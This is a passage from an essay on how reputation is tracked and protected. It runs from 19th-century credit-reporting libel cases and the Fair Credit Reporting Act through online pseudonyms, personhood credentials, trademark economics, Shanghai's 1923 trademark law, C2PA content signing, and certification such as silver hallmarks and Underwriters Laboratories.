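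Storekeepers had no right to see what correspondents had written about them. *Clarke has obtained Reports*, a conference paper on the agency's South Carolina ledgers, describes how some learned the contents anyway, from relatives or from creditors who subscribed. A companion paper, *Allow Me to Suggest that your Inquiry Is a Funk*, describes how Edward W. Bancroft, a Charleston dry-goods merchant and bank director, became a trusted source for the agency's correspondents. He used the position to improve the reputations of his family's businesses and of firms he had invested in. In a few cases merchants arranged sham inquiries from wholesalers to suggest confidence that did not exist. People with good connections could therefore improve their files, while a storekeeper without connections might never learn of an error.

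### Beardsley v. Tappan

John Beardsley kept a store with his brother Horace in Norwalk, Ohio. In 1848 the agency's correspondent there reported that Beardsley's wife was about to sue him for divorce, that he had transferred his property to others, and that the store would probably close. She had moved in with her sister but had not filed for divorce. Beardsley complained, but the correspondent stood by his report and the agency left the entry unchanged.

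The brothers sued Tappan for libel in New York. A few months later somebody filed a divorce petition in Ohio in Mrs Beardsley's name, which would have made the report look accurate. The lawyer who filed it admitted under questioning that he could not say he had ever spoken to her. Beardsley alleged that Tappan was behind the petition. When Benjamin Douglass, the agency's manager, refused to name the Norwalk correspondent in court, the judge jailed him for contempt. In 1851 the jury awarded the brothers $10,000, when the agency's profits averaged about $40,000.

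The legal question was liability for honest mistakes. Under the common law of the time, anyone who spread a false and damaging statement had to pay for the harm, however careful they had been. Qualified privilege was an exception for someone who spoke in good faith to a person with a proper interest in knowing, such as a merchant answering another merchant's question about a customer. The injured party could then win only by proving malice.

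Judge Samuel Betts told the Beardsley jury that the agency had no such privilege, because clerks had copied the report and read it to other clerks. Justice Samuel Nelson agreed in *Beardsley et al. v. Tappan*, the New York circuit court's 1867 decision refusing a new trial. He admitted that banning the agencies might harm a lender's right to inquire about customers. But he regarded them as an "organized system of espionage and inquisition" and thought that privilege should cover only a communication between individuals, a condition that no firm with branches and clerks could have met.

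In January 1871, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the judgment in *Tappan v. Beardsley* because the trial judge had let the jury hear the whole record of the Ohio divorce case, including testimony from witnesses Tappan had never had a chance to cross-examine. The reversal had nothing to do with privilege. Justice Samuel Miller, writing for the Court, thought the evidence had greatly increased an award that might have been too large even without it. The Court ordered a new trial, but after 22 years of litigation Beardsley let the matter drop.

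By then New York's highest court had begun to rule differently. In 1868 it held that an agency had qualified privilege when it reported in confidence to a subscriber with a financial interest in the person concerned. In 1871 it refused that protection to Bradstreet's weekly update sheets, because Bradstreet had sent the sheet at issue to 10,000 customers, few of whom had any dealings with the plaintiffs. By that reasoning, the ratings books had no protection either.

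### Did the courts come to accept the agencies?

Rowena Olegario argued in *A Culture of Credit* (2006) that judges gradually broadened what counted as a privileged communication, and that by the 1870s and 1880s their decisions had affirmed the legitimacy of the credit-reporting agencies' business. Creditors had come to value openness about borrowers more than strict accuracy.

Flandreau and Geisler Mesevage dispute this, citing the agency's own legal papers. In a brief from about 1907, its lawyers conceded that the courts had protected only confidential answers to a subscriber's particular question. In the published cases, judges recognised privilege in nine of the eleven about confidential answers and in none of the seven about update sheets or ratings books. Admirers of the agencies liked to quote Judge Van Syckel of New Jersey, who praised the common law for adapting to modern business,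 but his opinion was a dissent.

Flandreau and Geisler Mesevage also looked at disputes that never produced a published ruling. Of the 43 with a known outcome, 14 were dismissed on a technicality, plaintiffs dropped 13, and the agency settled 12 for an average of $250. Only four were decided in court, and the agency won two. Its general counsel spoke of "strangling" cases before trial. A plaintiff had to produce someone who had received the false report, usually a subscriber. The agency therefore warned subscribers that their contracts forbade them to testify and that they might be liable for the libel themselves. In one New Jersey case, witnesses said someone from the agency had threatened to ruin a firm's rating if a member of the firm testified.

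The two accounts agree on more than their tone suggests. Judges came to accept the confidential report, and quite early in New York. But the printed products, which lenders liked for their convenience, grew without that legal protection, and here the newer account has the better evidence. That evidence is still limited, because the surviving letters are a haphazard selection and a plaintiff who gave up may have had a poor case. Mesevage and Flandreau argue in a separate paper, *The Separation of Information and Lending and the Rise of Rating Agencies*, that the business also flourished in America because deficient bankruptcy law gave creditors little protection, which made it more valuable to know in advance who would pay.

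### The right to see the file

None of this litigation gave storekeepers the right to read what was in the ledger. They could learn of a false report only by luck, and they then had to prove that somebody had received it and outlast the agency's lawyers in court.

By the end of the century, credit reporting covered shoppers as well as merchants. Kiviat (2019) describes how retailers in the 1870s and 1880s, who no longer knew their customers personally, began sharing lists through trade associations. Consumer credit bureaus grew out of arrangements like these, and for decades people had little more access to the bureaus' files than the Beardsleys had to Tappan's.

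The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 changed this for American consumers. A lender who refuses someone because of a credit report must tell them which agency supplied it. The agency must disclose what is in the file, investigate any item the consumer disputes, and delete anything it finds to be wrong or can no longer verify. A consumer who still disagrees can add a short statement that later readers will see. Agencies must also leave out most negative information after seven years.

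In exchange, Congress gave the agencies something close to the protection that judges had denied their printed books. A consumer who learns of an error through the Act's disclosures generally can't sue the agency for defamation unless it acted with malice or meant to do harm. The Act covers people who seek credit, insurance or a job for themselves, so it doesn't cover reports on businesses, the kind Tappan sold.

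Credit files contain many errors, and consumers' right to dispute them brings many to light. In a study that the Federal Trade Commission reported to Congress in 2012, 1,001 consumers reviewed their credit reports with researchers' help. About one in five found a mistake that a credit reporting agency then corrected. For about one in twenty participants, the correction was large enough that they might have got a loan on better terms.

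### A name that is costly to abandon

A credit file is useful only if it stays attached to the right person. Tappan's clerks worked hard at this, because the same man might turn up in another town, with new partners or under a different firm's name. They linked his entries with cross-references and little pointing hands drawn in the margins. The agency boasted that it "made men take their real character along with them". When Robert Brown moved to Lynchburg after his bankruptcy, the agency kept up his record there, and a correspondent reckoned he would never make a dollar.

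On the internet, a person can often get a new name in a minute for free. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick modeled the consequences in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, strangers repeatedly meet at random, and each can cooperate or cheat. Everyone can see a name's history, but any player can drop a bad name and return under a new one. Other players cannot tell these returning cheats from real newcomers.

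Suppose a seller can gain $10 by posting a worthless parcel. If new names are free, the seller can cheat, change names and cheat again. Buyers could remove the profit from cheating by paying newcomers $1 less on each of their first ten sales, but each honest newcomer would lose $10 too. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where people sometimes cheat by mistake, no other arrangement sustains much more cooperation than treating newcomers worse until they have built a record. Charging a fee for each name would let people trust newcomers at once, but would shut out anyone who couldn't afford it.

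Resnick, Richard Zeckhauser, John Swanson and Kate Lockwood tested the value of an established name in *The Value of Reputation on eBay* (2006). A dealer with a long record on the auction site sold matched pairs of lots of vintage postcards, one lot under his usual name and the other under a new name. Because the lots were alike and the seller was the same, any consistent difference in price came from the name. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1 per cent more when he used his established name.

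In a smaller experiment, they compared new names that had one or two complaints with new names that had none. The complaints made no difference to what buyers would pay. This fits Friedman and Resnick's theory, since buyers who already distrust newcomers learn little from a complaint, but perhaps the buyers didn't read the complaints. One dealer in old postcards is a narrow basis for a general figure, and the gap might well be wider where buyers had more to lose.

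### Files on publishers and accounts

News publishers have names, so someone can keep a record of their conduct. NewsGuard, a company founded in 2018, employs journalists who score news websites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, including whether a site repeatedly publishes falsehoods, corrects its mistakes and discloses its owner. It explains each score in writing and asks the site to comment on its criticisms, which is more than Tappan did for storekeepers. Some American conservatives have accused the company of political bias, which it denies. Hause Lin and colleagues (2023) compared several sets of ratings and found that raters largely agree about which sites are reliable. The ratings therefore don't show the wild discrepancies Meagher complained of, though the raters could still share a bias.

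Readers may not use ratings even when the raters agree. Kevin Aslett and colleagues (2022) gave a random group of Americans a browser extension that displayed NewsGuard's ratings beside links. On average, the extension changed neither the quality of the news they read nor their belief in false stories, though people who had been reading the most unreliable sites showed signs of improvement. A reader loses little by believing a bad article. Wholesalers who trusted a bad storekeeper lost their goods, and even they never heard most of the credit reports.

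Easily replaced names are a problem for these ratings too, because the owner of a site with a terrible score can open another under a new address within the hour. By May 2025, NewsGuard had identified 1,271 websites that published AI-generated news with little or no human oversight.

Much of what people see online comes from individual accounts, which nobody rates, so readers have to judge an account by its own history. In November 2025 the social network X began showing on profiles when an account joined, which country it appeared to be based in and how many times it had changed its username. Readers soon noticed that some popular accounts about American politics seemed to operate from abroad. The location can be wrong, because people can disguise it, but the joining date comes from X's own records and users can't backdate it.

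A long account history used to be decent evidence of trustworthiness because someone had to spend years producing it. A language model can now keep up hundreds of plausible accounts at once, so a long history takes a dishonest operator little more effort than an honest one, and Spence's condition for an informative signal fails. People can also buy old accounts, or patiently build a good record before abusing it. In 2024 an engineer discovered that a contributor called Jia Tan had hidden a back door in xz Utils, a compression program that many Linux systems rely on. Jia Tan had done useful work on the project for more than two years and had gained the authority to publish new versions, so the account's record would have looked excellent to anyone who checked it.

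### Proof of personhood

To stop one operator from building up a thousand respectable histories, a site would have to limit each person to one account. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Personhood credentials* (2024). An issuer would give each person at most one digital credential, which proves that the holder is a real person but otherwise keeps them anonymous.

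In one design, an issuer such as a government office checks that you are a person who has not enrolled before. Your phone creates a secret key, and the issuer adds the matching public key to a list. When you join a website, your phone uses a zero-knowledge proof (a calculation that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else) to show that you hold the secret for some key on the list, but not which one. Your phone also computes a pseudonym for you by hashing your secret together with the site's name. The pseudonym is always the same on that site, so you can't return as somebody new after a ban, but it is unrelated to your pseudonyms on other sites.

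Friedman and Resnick had sketched something very similar in 2001. They suggested free pseudonyms that nobody could replace, each valid for one kind of activity, and an encryption method that kept even the issuer from knowing who held which pseudonym.

The main objection to any lasting identity is that it threatens privacy. A critic of the mercantile agencies complained in 1853 that wherever a merchant went to buy goods, a report of his character had got there before him. A permanent online name could expose far more, including the politics, illnesses and private lives of people who now rely on a pseudonym, such as dissidents or victims of abuse. Some photographers leave their names out of Content Credentials for similar reasons.

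Adler and colleagues reply that a site needs to know only that you are one person and have not been there before. Because your pseudonym differs from site to site, two sites could not match your accounts by comparing records, even with the issuer's help. This is a good answer to the fear of a single file on everybody, provided that sites don't also ask for a phone number or a passport.

The reply has a drawback, however. A storekeeper's file followed him from one wholesaler to the next, but if nobody can link a person's accounts, a swindler banned from one marketplace can start again on another, and so can a propagandist. Users could choose to carry a good record from one site to another, but people with bad records would leave them behind. The old letters of recommendation had the same problem.

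Issuers would also hold considerable power, since anyone they refused might lose access to much of the internet. Some people have no identity documents, and using biometric checks instead creates other problems. The company now called World offered people a digital identity in return for an iris scan. Kenya suspended its enrolments in August 2023, and in March 2024 Spain's data protection agency ordered it to stop collecting data.

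The system also can't verify who is typing. Someone could rent out a credential to the operator of an AI system, and Adler and colleagues accept that issuers can only limit this, for instance by making credentials expire. But each credential would still allow only one account per site, so an operator who wanted a thousand accounts on a site would have to recruit a thousand people.

Mistakes are also more serious when people can't replace their names. Today a user wrongly banned from a site can usually open another account. A personhood credential would prevent this, so the user would need the protections American borrowers gained in 1970: a way to see the accusation, a duty on the site to investigate it, and a date after which it no longer counts.

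## Trademark law: a name that others may not use

A good record helps an honest seller only while nobody else can trade under the same name. The postcard dealer on eBay could charge more because only his account could use his established name. A soap maker in 1850 had less protection, since anyone with a printing press could copy the wrapper. Trademark law lets the maker take the copier to court. It sets no standard of quality, so the owner of a famous name can legally make the soap worse. The prospect of losing the name's future earnings discourages this, and economists have worked out how large those earnings must be to do so.

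### What a name must earn

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) argues that sellers whose promises no court would enforce will still keep their word if customers pay enough above cost to make their future business worth having. *Brand Names* (Klein, 2021) compares a brand's value to collateral, the property a borrower loses by defaulting. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980) derives the lowest price at which sellers do not profit from cheating.

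Suppose a good tin of meat costs $8 to make, and a bad one that looks identical costs $5. Each customer buys one tin per period, discovers its quality on opening it, and never returns after a bad one. The interest rate is 10 per cent per period. At price p, an honest maker earns p − 8 from a customer now and in every later period, which is worth 11 times that amount today. A cheat earns p − 5 once. If c_H and c_L are the costs of good and bad tins and r is the interest rate, honesty pays at least as well as cheating when

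(p − c_H)(1 + r)/r ≥ p − c_L,

which simplifies to

p ≥ c_H + r(c_H − c_L).

Here the price must be at least 8 + 0.1 × 3 = $8.30. At that price, a maker earns 30 cents a period by staying honest, worth $3.30 today, or $3.30 immediately by cheating. At $8.20, staying honest is worth only $2.20 today, while cheating earns $3.20. If competition pushed the price down to the $8 cost, every maker would do better by cheating.

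Shapiro showed that established firms have already paid for the extra 30 cents they earn. Nobody trusts a newcomer, so it must sell its first good tin at $5, the price of a bad one, and lose $3. At 10 per cent interest, an income of 30 cents a period is worth exactly $3, which equals that loss.

The price needed to keep a seller honest rises when customers are less likely to notice cheating or buy less often. If they notice only one bad tin in ten, it rises to $11. If they notice every time but buy only once in ten periods, it is about $12.78. A brand is therefore a better guarantee for soap, which people buy often and can judge quickly, than for roofs. The argument also assumes that buyers know roughly what good and bad products cost to make, since otherwise they can't tell whether the price is high enough. A later paper, *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality When Buyers Do Not Know the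 Sellers' Cost?*, criticises Klein and Leffler's model on this point.

### How imitation spoils the bargain

An imitator who copies the label can sell a $5 tin for $8.30 and has no reputation of its own to lose. The premium that keeps the real maker honest also attracts the imitator.

Imitation also gives the real maker less reason to be honest. Suppose that in each period fakes have a one-in-five chance of driving a customer away, however good the real tins are. The maker can then expect fewer future sales, so honesty is worthwhile only if the price is at least about $9.13. If the chance is one in two, the price must be at least $11.60. But customers who know about the fakes will want to pay less. If fakes become common enough, no price satisfies both sides, and the maker may as well fill the tins with rubbish too.

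### Brands before trademark law

Medieval craftsmen had this problem and little law to help them. *Brand Names Before the Industrial Revolution* (Richardson, 2008) describes how people bought cloth and tools from travelling merchants or at fairs, seldom knew who had made them, and might buy a cooking pot once in a lifetime. Richardson estimates that a cloth maker could cut costs by about 15 per cent by using coarse wool instead of fine.

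Guilds, associations of craftsmen in the same town and trade, responded by inspecting their own members. Under rules that London's pewterers adopted in 1348, a member who sold pewter adulterated with lead lost the metal. The city authorities punished a second offence, and the guild expelled a member for a third. Expulsion was a serious threat because guilds also supported members in hard times and buried them when they died.

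Guilds then had to make their goods recognisable to buyers, so they used features that outsiders would find expensive to copy, such as a particular colour of cloth, or pewter that rang at a certain pitch when tapped with a spoon. Each town's cloth had its own dimensions, which depended on the size of the looms and other equipment. Merchants from Douai once asked the king of England to let them keep importing cloth in their usual size, because buyers recognised it and changing the equipment would cost a great deal. Damascus steel had a wavy pattern that came from impurities in ore mined in southern India and from methods the smiths kept secret.

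These features met Spence's condition, since the genuine maker could produce them more cheaply than a cheat could. They did not always work. When researchers analysed swords that scholars had accepted as classic Damascus blades, one in four was counterfeit. In English courts, a guild could sue someone who passed off inferior goods as the guild's, but it had no claim against a perfect copy, which did not harm its reputation.

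Until recently, television bulletins had features that were hard to imitate, such as an expensive studio and a presenter whose voice viewers knew. Generative AI can now reproduce both for very little money, which puts a broadcaster in much the same position as a manufacturer whose wrapper any printer could copy.

### The statutes

Manufacturers in the nineteenth century sold more and more goods in packets and bottles under printed names, and they wanted more than the scattered protection courts offered. France passed a national law in 1857 that let makers deposit their marks with the local commercial court and punished counterfeiters with fines and prison. In 1862 Britain made it a crime to forge a trademark with intent to defraud. An Act of 1875 then set up a public register, so that an owner no longer had to prove in every case that the public connected the mark with the firm. The Act accepted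 for registration a firm's name in distinctive lettering, a special label or a written signature. The first entry was the red triangle of the brewer Bass.

The United States began federal trademark registration in 1870 and added criminal penalties in 1876. Prosecutors soon charged several men with selling imitations of well-known champagnes and whiskey, but the cases failed in 1879 when the Supreme Court struck down the legislation. Congress had relied on its power to protect inventors and authors, but the Court held that a trademark requires neither invention nor originality. The law also went beyond Congress's power over commerce, because it covered trade within a single state.

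Owners could still sue in state courts under the common law. Congress restored registration in 1881 for marks used in foreign trade and extended it in 1905 to trade between states. The Lanham Act of 1946, which still governs American trademarks, replaced the earlier statutes.

### Customers as property, customers as victims

On one reading of the early trademark cases, judges were mainly protecting producers from competitors who took their customers by deceiving the public, and shoppers benefited only incidentally. Modern lawyers often say instead that trademark law exists to protect shoppers from confusion.

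A 1912 case fits this reading well. Borden's Condensed Milk Company, a famous dairy firm, tried to stop a new business from selling ice cream under the name Borden. A federal appeals court refused, reasoning that the newcomer had taken no trade from the milk company, which did not sell ice cream, and that the possibility of shoppers being misled did not give the company a case.

Courts did sometimes consider shoppers' interests. In 1883 the Supreme Court heard a claim by the Manhattan Medicine Company, which sold a patent medicine called Atwood's bitters, against a competitor that had copied the name and label. The company's own label said that Moses Atwood made the bitters in Georgetown, Massachusetts, but the company made them in New York. The Court refused to stop the competitor because the company was itself deceiving the public. Even here, the shoppers' interest came up only because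 a producer had sued.

Because trademark law focuses on producers, it probably had people willing to enforce it. Someone who buys a fake tin loses a few dollars and has little reason to hire a lawyer, but the maker of the real tin may lose thousands of customers, so it has reason to watch the market and pay for a lawsuit. Merchants had no such ally against a false credit report. John Beardsley had to fight the Mercantile Agency for 22 years with his own money.

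But an owner sues only to protect its own business. If a famous maker quietly reduces the quality of its tins, no trademark owner has reason to sue. If an imitator's victims were never the owner's customers, the owner may not care. An owner may also sue a competitor who has deceived nobody, hoping the cost of defending the case will drive the competitor away.

### Shanghai, 1923

Almost every country that adopted trademark law did so gradually, alongside other reforms, which makes the law's effects hard to measure. China's first trademark law, however, took effect suddenly. Alfaro, Bao and colleagues (2022) used business directories, newspapers and court reports to reconstruct what happened next in Shanghai. They most recently revised their paper, *Trademark Protection and International Firms*, in January 2026.

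Shanghai's foreign-run districts contained thousands of traders and as many as 22 legal systems. Foreigners accused of copying a mark went before their own country's consular court, and the Japanese court usually favoured Japanese defendants. British and American companies complained constantly of Japanese imitations. Lea & Perrins, the maker of Worcestershire sauce, ran an advertisement in 1920 telling customers to look for its signature in white across the red label.

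The Chinese government passed its trademark law on 9 May 1923 without consulting foreign powers. It wanted to show that China had a modern legal system, so that foreigners would give up their special courts. Companies on both sides of the trademark disputes objected, but then hurried to register their marks before anyone else could. Registration cost 40 silver dollars, about the price of twenty cases of beer. Firms registered 13,736 marks by 1927.

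Penalties became much harsher. In the reported cases from 1920 to 1923, about 40 per cent of defendants won and another 40 per cent only had to promise not to do it again. From 1924 to 1926, 73 per cent paid fines averaging $200, and 18 per cent went to prison for an average of five weeks. Prison mattered especially for local dealers, because a manufacturer of fakes could reimburse their fines but couldn't go to prison for them.

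Alfaro and colleagues compared products that rely heavily on trademarks, such as medicines and cosmetics, with products that do not, such as firearms and musical instruments, before and after the law. They gauged reliance from trademark registrations in eight other countries, so conditions in China could not affect this measure. They also compared Western firms, which filed most of the complaints, with Japanese firms, which were accused most often. The employment figures came from a yearly directory that listed firms' employees by name.

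In products with average reliance on trademarks, Western firms' employment rose by 4.6 per cent after the law, while Japanese firms' employment fell by 19.7 per cent. In the ten categories that relied on trademarks most, Western firms' employment rose by 7.5 per cent and Japanese firms' fell by 31.9 per cent. The shift appeared in consumer goods but hardly at all in materials sold to other firms, whose buyers were experts and bought repeatedly. Newspaper advertisements warning about imitations became about 40 per cent less likely to appear in a given month, apparently because trademark owners felt less need to teach customers how to spot fakes.

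Nationality is a crude way to separate victims from imitators, and Japanese firms had other troubles in these years, including Chinese boycotts and the earthquake that devastated Tokyo in September 1923. The comparison removes anything that affected all Japanese firms equally. A boycott that fell hardest on branded consumer goods would be a more serious problem because those goods rely on trademarks, but the estimates held up when the researchers allowed for such shocks. They also sorted firms by whether officials had approved or rejected their trademark applications, and again the approved firms grew while the rejected ones shrank, though that sample is small. In the comparison by nationality, about four-fifths of the gap came from the decline of the Japanese firms, so the evidence that the law hurt imitators is stronger than the evidence that it made genuine producers grow.

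Middlemen also benefited, and these results may be the most useful for thinking about digital media. Before 1923, Chinese agents sometimes mixed genuine and counterfeit goods, knowingly or not, so foreign producers took a risk by relying on an agent. After 1923, Chinese agents who dealt in trademark-reliant goods hired more staff and gained more foreign clients, with the entire increase in clients coming from Western firms. Western firms also put more Chinese employees into sales and management.

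Prices did not change significantly on average. They fell where competition was strong or firms had spent heavily on warning advertisements, and rose where quality varied most, presumably because customers would pay more to be sure a product was genuine. For products of average reliance, about 2.9 more Western firms sold each product, so the law does not seem to have shut out competitors.

An older version of the study, *Trademarks as Intellectual Property*, found no significant effect from the foreign courts or from the treaties of 1902 and 1903, in which China agreed to protect foreign marks. Shanghai already had working courts and professional police in 1923, and the new law gave them one set of rules to enforce. The law might have done little in a city without such courts and police.

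### Protection as a shelter

The Federal Trademark Dilution Act, which the United States adopted in the mid-1990s, let owners of "famous" marks object to uses that weakened a mark's distinctiveness, even if no shopper mistook one firm for the other. A Supreme Court decision in 2003 removed most of the Act's force.

Heath and Mace (2019), in *The Strategic Effects of Trademark Protection*, compared firms that probably had famous marks with other firms. The better-protected firms' return on assets rose by 1.7 percentage points, or 12 per cent of their earlier profits. Trademark lawsuits increased sharply, and fewer new competitors entered the affected markets. The better-protected firms also recalled unsafe products more often, spent less on research and introduced fewer new products, even though protection was supposed to reward quality.

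These results are compatible with those from Shanghai. The Chinese law stopped firms from impersonating others, while the American law strengthened firms that were already well protected against impersonation. Heath and Mace say their study doesn't test the basic right to stop infringement. It does suggest that having a good name to lose keeps a firm honest only while customers can go elsewhere. In the tin example, the cheat loses every customer after one bad tin, but a firm with less competition has less to fear from selling one.

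Something similar could happen in digital media if only large publishers could afford recognised credentials, or if platforms promoted signed material so heavily that nobody saw the rest. Established publishers would then gain some protection from newcomers as well as impostors.

### Publishers and governments sign their work

A signed record gives publishers a label that outsiders can't copy. This improves on the printed trademark, which was protected only by the threat of a lawsuit.

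Broadcasters discussed how to use C2PA, a standard for signing media, at a summit in Tokyo on 13 October 2026. Kodera (2026) reports in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* ("AI disinformation spreading in Ukraine"), an article for the Japanese site ITmedia, that people once hoped such signatures would help expose fakes, but that the task is now to sign genuine material. A broadcaster has to sign material when it is shot, use its own identity, and check what its publishing system preserves. Sony released the first video camera that supports C2PA in 2025, but specialist news-editing software generally doesn't support the standard. A signature would also have to survive transmission to the viewer's television.

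The British government is trying the same approach. On 6 October 2026 its communications service announced a trial of Content Credentials on some of its digital material over the following weeks. According to Government Communications' *Content Credentials*, anyone can use a free tool, such as one from Adobe, to check whether an item came from an official channel and whether somebody edited it or used AI.

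Like the Lea & Perrins advertisement, this advice tells the public which mark to look for and how. Such advertisements became rarer in Shanghai once the law made imitation risky. The British trial creates no comparable risk for impostors. A forger can still publish a fake announcement without a credential, and most people will not run it through a checking tool.

Signing also does less to keep a government honest than a trademark does to keep a food company honest. A buyer who opens a bad tin can switch to another brand, but a citizen who finds an official statement misleading can't get tax rules from another government. Losing votes is a real penalty for ministers, but it depends on many things besides the accuracy of a video.

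Publishers can lose customers by publishing false stories, but readers may not recognise them. If readers recognise one false story in ten, the price in the tin example must be $11 for honesty to be more profitable than deception, and many online readers pay nothing. Credentials reduce the damage from impostors but do little to reduce a publisher's own temptation to deceive.

A publisher's name can also pass to a new owner. In 2024 Wired reported that a Serbian businessman had acquired the web address of The Hairpin, a well-liked women's site that had closed, and was filling it with AI-generated articles. In Shapiro's terms, he was milking a reputation that other people had built. A signature would have shown only that the site's current owner published the articles.

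### Getty Images v. Stability AI

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, prints its name across the preview copies it puts online. Stability AI trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on pictures from the web, including many of these previews. As a result, the software sometimes put a distorted Getty or iStock watermark (iStock is another Getty brand) on pictures it generated. A viewer could think such a picture came from a photo agency.

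Getty sued Stability in London in 2023. It dropped its main copyright claims during the trial, including the claim about training, partly because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court held that Stability had infringed Getty's trademarks in some instances. Early versions of the software, when used through Stability's own services, had produced iStock watermarks, and a later version had produced a Getty watermark. Stability argued that users were responsible for what they generated, but the judge disagreed because the company controlled the training that caused the watermarks to appear.

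She called her findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope". Getty could not show how many such watermarks British users had generated in practice, and she found no evidence of any from the newest versions. She also rejected the claim that the watermarks had damaged the reputation of Getty's brands, for lack of evidence that they had changed customers' behaviour.

Getty had a famous name, a visible copy of it and a known defendant, yet it won only a narrow victory after nearly three years. Its chief executive said in 2025 that the company was spending millions of dollars on a single case and could not afford to pursue every infringement. If owners enforce their trademarks only when it is worth it to them, a small photo agency would probably not have sued.

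### Registering a face

Some people are trying to use trademark law to protect their own likeness. In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the actor Matthew McConaughey had obtained eight US trademark registrations. They cover short clips of him, including one of him standing on a porch, and a recording of his catchphrase "Alright, alright, alright". His lawyers hope the prospect of a federal lawsuit will deter people from making AI versions of him without permission, though one of them admitted he did not know what a court would decide.

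Registering a clip doesn't make the actor the owner of every image of his face. He would have a good case against a company that sold tequila with a synthetic copy of his voice. Musicians have won such cases without registering anything. After Frito-Lay advertised Doritos with a singer who imitated Tom Waits, a jury awarded Waits more than $2 million, and an appeals court upheld most of the award in 1992. The actor would have a harder time against someone who made a fake video of him endorsing a politician and sold nothing.

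Famous people have the most valuable names to protect. A schoolteacher whose face appears in a fake video is harmed, but trademark law offers her almost nothing because customers don't recognise her face as a brand.

### Who can sue over a false credential

Suppose a forger makes a certificate in the name of a well-known newspaper and uses it to sign a fake photograph. A checking tool would not show the photograph's record as Trusted, but some readers might see only the newspaper's name. The newspaper has the clearest claim, because the forger has used its mark to mislead its readers. American courts can order an infringer to stop and to hand over the profits. For deliberate counterfeiting, they can award up to $2 million per mark for each type of goods or service.

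A trademark owner may be unable to collect damages from an infringer. In a Russian influence campaign known as Doppelganger, the operators copied the websites of newspapers such as Le Monde and the Washington Post and filled the copies with invented stories. They were not seeking profit and were out of reach of the newspapers' lawyers. In September 2024 the U.S. Justice Department seized 32 web addresses linked to the campaign, relying partly on criminal trademark law. The newspapers' trademarks were useful here because a government was willing to act on them.

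Trademark infringement doesn't cover a news agency that signs a staged photograph under its own name, because the agency has not used anyone else's mark. The Lanham Act, the American trademark statute, also allows claims for false advertising, but the Supreme Court held in Lexmark v. Static Control (2014) that the person suing must have lost sales or suffered damage to a business reputation. Kratzke (2016) welcomes this limit, arguing that trademark law should protect the benefits buyers and sellers get from trade. The limit also prevents a deceived viewer from suing under the Act. A competing agency could sue if it had lost business because of the false credential, but it would have trouble proving that a customer left because of one photograph.

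Photographers may have a claim under American copyright law when somebody removes or falsifies the information that identifies their work. The court can award between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation, without proof of financial loss. The photographer must show that the person did it knowingly and had reason to know it would help hide or enable copying. A website that strips the metadata from every uploaded picture only to make the files smaller can argue that it did not intend to hide or enable copying.

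Public agencies can act for people who have no claim of their own. Since April 2024, a U.S. Federal Trade Commission rule against impersonating businesses and government bodies has allowed the agency to seek refunds for victims and civil penalties. The rule covers impersonation in commerce, so it fits a fake tax office that asks for payment better than a fake minister who announces a war. If someone uses a forged AI label to discredit a bystander's genuine video, the bystander has no brand or lost sales on which to base a claim.

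## Certification: a third party vouches for the goods

A trademark makes a seller answerable for faults that customers discover, but some faults stay hidden long after the sale. A family that follows Jewish dietary law can't taste whether the butcher has substituted ordinary beef for kosher, and most people who buy badly insulated wire never have a fire. In the example of the tins, the fewer bad tins customers notice, the higher the price needed to keep the maker honest, and if they notice none, no price is high enough.

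Economists call such features credence qualities, because buyers have to take them on trust. *Private Third-Party Verification of Product Claims* (Lytton, 2023) notes that honest sellers can set themselves apart by having a third party verify their claims. Unlike an ordinary trademark, a certification mark is open to any producer who meets the standard. The mark's owner checks the goods and generally may not sell them. The law firm Keltie warns that the owner of a British or EU certification mark can lose it by trading in what it certifies. A certifier announces whether a thing or a firm has passed, whereas a credit report left the lender to judge the risk.

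### Hallmarks

Pure silver is too soft for everyday use, so smiths harden it with copper, and a dishonest smith can add too much. Sterling silver is 92.5 per cent pure, but a cup that is only 80 per cent pure looks much the same. In 1300 an English statute made sterling the minimum and forbade smiths to sell a piece until the wardens of their craft had tested it and stamped it with a leopard's head. From 1363 each smith also had to add his own mark. In 1478 the Goldsmiths' Company, the London guild, began testing silver at its hall, which is where the word "hallmark" comes from. It also began stamping each piece with a letter that changed every year.

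To test a cup, the assayer scraped a little metal from it, weighed the scrapings, wrapped them in lead and heated them in a small dish of bone ash. The lead and copper soaked into the dish and left a bead of nearly pure silver. If 100 grains of scrapings left a bead of 92.5 grains, the cup was sterling. Assayers took metal from every part of a piece, since a smith might use good silver for the bowl and bad silver for the foot. If a piece failed, they could break it up and hand back the metal.

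The maker's mark identified the smith to punish for bad silver, and the date letter is usually thought to have identified the assayer who passed it. A statute of 1477 had made the Goldsmiths' Company answerable for substandard silver that carried its stamp, so the Company needed to know which official had approved it. The letter was useful even decades later because silver keeps its composition, so anyone who doubted a mark could have the piece tested again.

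The Act of 1773 that gave Birmingham and Sheffield their own assay offices also required each office to keep some of the scrapings from the silver it passed and send them to the Royal Mint for a yearly test. The assayers worked for a body close to the trade, and smiths paid for the service, but the Mint, which was outside the trade, could now detect when they had passed substandard silver.

Hallmarks could be moved from one piece of silver to another. After Parliament began taxing silver by weight in 1720, some smiths avoided the tax by having a small piece marked, cutting out the marks and soldering them into a larger one. The hash in a C2PA Content Credential prevents this kind of transfer because it matches only the file that was signed. Britain still requires hallmarks on most gold and silver articles, though the date letter became optional in 1999.

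### Underwriters Laboratories

The Great Chicago Fire of 1871 destroyed more than 17,000 buildings, and other American cities had fires on a similar scale. City governments did little about them, according to Lytton's *Competitive Third-Party Regulation* (2014), because officials lacked the expertise to judge materials and the staff to inspect buildings, and because developers and ordinary citizens resisted anything that made building more expensive.

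Fire insurers had a stronger motive, since they paid for the damage. In 1895 their national board funded an engineer, William Henry Merrill, to test building materials and electrical devices. He and a small staff completed 75 tests that year on a budget of $3,000. The operation became Underwriters Laboratories, or UL, in 1901. By 1922 its label was on 500 million products. UL inspected factories as well as testing samples, because a manufacturer could otherwise submit a good lamp and sell bad ones.

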